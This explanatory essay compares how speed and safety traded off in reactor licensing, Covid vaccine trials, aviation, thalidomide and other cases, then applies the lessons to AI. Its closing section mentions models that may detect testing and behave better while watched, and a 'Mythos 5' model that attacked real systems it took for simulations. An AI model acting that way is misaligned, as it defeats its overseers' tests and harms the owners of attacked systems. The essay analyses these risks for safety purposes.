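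Later reactors went through much longer reviews. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) compared how long each reactor waited for its operating licence with how many minor safety incidents it later reported, and found that a 1 percent longer review was associated with 0.4 percent fewer incidents a month. A 1971 court ruling forced the commission to examine environmental effects more fully. Reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before the ruling and 46 months for those under review when it came. Benson estimates that an increase of that size is associated with about 27 percent fewer incidents.

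Benson controlled for the reactors' age and technical features, but he doesn't claim to have shown that longer reviews caused the difference. A utility that expected a hard review may have built more carefully because of the review's strictness rather than its length. A 1979 study by the economist Linda Cohen, which Benson describes, suggests that reviewers used some of the time for safety. It found that hearings with objections about reactor accidents took 11 months longer, whereas purely procedural objections made no clear difference.

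Fewer minor reactor incidents don't necessarily mean a better outcome, because utilities often burned coal where reactors came late or not at all. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. If that estimate is even roughly right, a delay that kept coal plants running could easily have killed more people than the safer reactors saved.

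### Covid-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the first two vaccines that December. Vaccines normally take many years to develop, and the previous record was about four. Developers saved most of the time by waiting less between steps. Companies planned each stage of the trials before the previous one had finished, and governments paid them to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Manufacturing early risked wasting doses if a vaccine failed, as some did, but it didn't require giving anyone an untested vaccine.

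The fast development of the Covid vaccines still included large trials. Pfizer's had about 43,500 participants and Moderna's about 30,400, and roughly half in each received the vaccine. Pfizer did its final analysis after 170 participants had caught Covid, eight of them in the vaccinated group. The trials recorded this many cases quickly because the virus was spreading fast. If it had spread a third as fast, recording them would have taken about three times as long, however hard the researchers worked.

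The Food and Drug Administration also required companies to follow at least half the participants for two months after their last dose. The White House resisted the requirement because it ruled out a vaccine before the November election, but the agency kept it.

The trials still missed some rare harms. If a side effect occurs in about one in 7,000 people, a trial that vaccinates 22,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, and the chance is lower for rarer effects. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous kind of blood clot about once in 300,000 doses, so a trial would have needed some 900,000 vaccinated people to have the same chance of including one. (Its trial did include one such clot, but a single case couldn't show that the vaccine was responsible.) Heart inflammation after the Pfizer vaccine was most common in boys of 16 and 17, with about one report for every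 9,400 second doses, and most patients recovered. Running the same trials for another year would have found few of these cases because the trials had too few participants.

Doctors found the clots by monitoring people after vaccination. In April 2021, after six reports among nearly seven million doses, American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days. More reports brought the total to 15, and doctors learned that the usual drug for blood clots could make these clots worse. Vaccination then resumed with a warning. The short pause was productive because people knew what to look for and where to report it.

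Early manufacturing did go wrong at a factory in Baltimore, where workers contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with ingredients from another one and ruined about 15 million doses. The contaminated vaccine might have caused a second Cutter incident, but a check revealed the mistake before any of the batch reached patients.

Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use. Even if the true figure is half that, another year of caution would have led to millions more deaths. But developing the vaccines quickly depended partly on years of slower research on related viruses and on mRNA, the method behind the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines.

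### How flying became safer

Commercial aviation is probably the best example for people who think growth and safety go together. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has tracked the risk for decades, puts it at one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell 39-fold, halving about every nine years, while the number of passengers grew from about 300 million in 1970 to 4.5 billion in 2019.

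As air traffic grew, investigators had more to learn from. They could usually recover the wreckage after a crash, and from the 1960s most airliners carried flight recorders. Regulators could then require a change on every aircraft of the same type as the one that crashed. None of this depended on traffic growing slowly. But manufacturers also spent years testing each new model, so aviation shows only that a technology can spread quickly while its safety checks stay slow.

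The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, showed that a pause can fail to prevent another accident if investigators don't find the actual fault. After a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, its airline grounded the fleet. Engineers thought fire was a likely cause and made dozens of changes, and the Comets resumed flying after ten weeks. Just over two weeks later, another one broke up. The two crashes killed 56 people.

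This time the government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly. Engineers put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights. The metal cracked after the equivalent of about 3,000. This second pause lasted until they knew the cause, whereas the first had ended when they ran out of plausible repairs. Other manufacturers learned from the result without losing aircraft of their own. By the time the Comet returned in 1958, Boeing was about to overtake it.

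### Thalidomide and the drugs that came late

In September 1960 the Food and Drug Administration gave a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey, an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept replying that the evidence of safety was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. After reading a British report of nerve damage, she also asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company contacted the agency about 50 times to press for approval, but couldn't answer her question.

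In November 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe malformations in babies. More than 10,000 children worldwide were affected. About 17 known cases occurred in the United States because the company had already given the drug to doctors there as part of its trials.

Kelsey's delay clearly prevented harm, and it is often cited as proof that caution works. But the decisive evidence came from trial and error that harmed patients in other countries. If every government had waited with the same information, nobody would have learned about the malformations in those 14 months unless someone had also done the study her question called for.

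Congress responded in 1962 by requiring drug makers to prove that a drug worked and to get the agency's approval before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without doing much to keep out ineffective ones. Some of that fall must have had other causes, since the number of new drugs also fell in other countries.

In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 Americans a year. Practolol later proved to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and British doctors largely stopped using it in 1975. Similar drugs did save many lives without this side effect, so Wardell was right that waiting for this type of drug led to avoidable deaths, but the same delay also protected Americans from practolol.

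A later estimate supports speed more clearly. Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated in 2008 that the faster drug reviews of the 1990s, which companies' fees paid for, had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn by companies had cost no more than 56,000 years of life, so there was a net gain even if some approvals close to a deadline were careless. Much of the saving came from hiring reviewers, which reduces the wait for a review without necessarily making the review itself faster.

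### What people cut and who could stop

| Case | What people cut | When failures showed | Could they contain the harm? | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter vaccine | Outside checks on batches | Within two weeks | Partly; infected children spread the virus | The government, which stopped it after the first cases |
| Challenger | Study of the last flight | Warning signs for years, then at launch | Not for the crew | NASA managers, who went ahead |
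| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilot training and scrutiny of one system | 17 months after entering service | By grounding the fleet | Boeing and the FAA, which waited for a second crash |
| US reactors | Experience with smaller units | After years | Mostly, but not the costs | A commission that also promoted reactors |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Waiting between stages | Weeks or months after release | Mostly | Regulators, who did pause one vaccine |
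| Commercial aviation | Few checks, as traffic grew | Usually at the crash | To one aircraft, then one type | Airlines and regulators |
| Thalidomide in the US | Nothing; Kelsey added time | After 14 months, through use abroad | In the US, mostly | Kelsey |
| Late heart drugs | Nothing; review was long | Hardly visible, as nobody counted missed treatments | By approving sooner | The drug agency, under little pressure to hurry |

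The first four rows suggest that there has been a trade-off between speed and safety. In each case, people saved time or money by doing without a particular kind of evidence, and the harm came from a problem that evidence might have revealed. The Covid vaccines suggest that doing something quickly isn't always dangerous.

A shortage of time explains less about these disasters than it seems to. Before they happened, Eddy had found live virus in the polio vaccine, the booster engineers had objected to launching in the cold, and Boeing's test pilot had needed ten seconds to respond in the simulator. The people who could have acted either didn't hear about these warnings or had reasons to continue, and extra months might not have changed that. Reactors are the clearest exception, because nobody could have known how a 1,000-megawatt plant would behave over several years without running one for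 that long.

Someone had the power to stop in every case in the table, so that power can't be enough either. It worked best where the person who held it was not responsible for the schedule, as with Kelsey. The Atomic Energy Commission and NASA's managers had the same power but also wanted their programmes to succeed on time.

### What a list of disasters leaves out

Inquiries find schedule pressure after most disasters, but it's also common in projects that go well, so finding it doesn't show that it caused the failure. If 900 of every 1,000 large projects ran under pressure, and 1 percent failed whether or not they were under pressure, investigators would still find it in nine of the ten failures. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions safely before the Challenger disaster, the later ones under much the same pressure.

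Hasty decisions that turn out well attract less attention. In August 2020 Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine after trials on 76 people, before any large trial. Its developers later reported that it was 91.6 percent effective, though outside scientists questioned their data. If the developers were right, the gamble succeeded, but it was still a bad one because nobody knew at the time that the vaccine would work. A historian who looked only at results would count that success as evidence for speed.

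Counting only disasters also leaves out the harm from delay. The vaccine that paralysed children is well known, but patients who died because a heart drug was delayed are hard to tell apart from others who died of heart disease.

A fair test would compare a fast and a slow version of the same project, and such pairs are rare. Thalidomide comes closest, since different countries made opposite decisions about the same drug. But the case is famous because it went so badly. If the drug had proved safe, as many others did, Kelsey's delay would have looked like bureaucracy. In the Cutter incident, several companies made the same vaccine under the same rushed licence, and most of the harm came from one of them. That suggests haste made an accident possible without making it likely at any one company.

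People also survived all of these cases and could correct what went wrong. Choosing examples more carefully can't avoid this, because nobody would be left to study a technology that had killed everyone. We can therefore learn little about the chance of such a catastrophe from the fact that none has happened.

In 1942, the physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, and they were right. In 1954, other American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react, and the fallout poisoned islanders and fishermen. Both groups calculated carefully, but only the second could have learned from a mistake, because igniting the atmosphere would have killed everyone.

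### Carrying the lessons over to AI

Human behavior caused much of what went wrong in these cases, and it could cause similar problems at AI companies. Boeing watched Airbus much as OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other. NASA prepared each launch before it had understood the last one. Similarly, in August 2026 Anthropic found a break-in from January that it had missed while building newer models. "Design by extrapolation" also fairly describes training a much larger model because a smaller one worked. The regulators of the 1960s had nearly five times the work per person, and any government that sets up an AI agency after the boom has started could find its staff similarly overloaded.

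The development of Covid vaccines suggests that AI companies could safely save some time, for example by building secure test environments and booking outside testers before a model is ready. But vaccine makers had agreed beforehand what would count as success. They knew what an infection was and could calculate how many they needed to see. AI developers have no similar measure of whether a model shares their aims, so they can't say which stages are needed to check this and which are just waiting time.

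Software is easier to correct than an aircraft. A company can change an AI model within hours if the model runs on the company's own computers, and can repeat a test thousands of times without risking a crew. Being able to fix faults quickly favours faster development when the faults are ordinary, such as a chatbot giving bad advice. It helps less when millions of people are using a model and every copy has the same flaw. The 737 MAX also had a flaw shared by every aircraft, but there were only a few hundred of them, and regulators could at least find and ground them all.

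The larger difference is that a capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which an O-ring cannot do. Engineers could trust that a fuselage would crack in a test tank as it would in the air. Nearly the reverse happened in the Mythos 5 incident, when the model attacked real systems that it had misidentified as simulated. In both cases, a model's behaviour in a test would be a poor guide to its behaviour outside it.

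Aviation became safe through half a century of crash investigations, and even the worst crashes killed few people beyond those directly involved. AI has begun to have accidents that developers can study in the same way, such as the attack on Hugging Face. If the worst AI failures are larger versions of these accidents, AI could become safer much as flying did, and faster development might even bring the lessons sooner. But if the worst failure is of a new kind and leaves no chance to correct it, developers are in a position more like that of the physicists in 1942, who had to calculate correctly whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere before they tested one.
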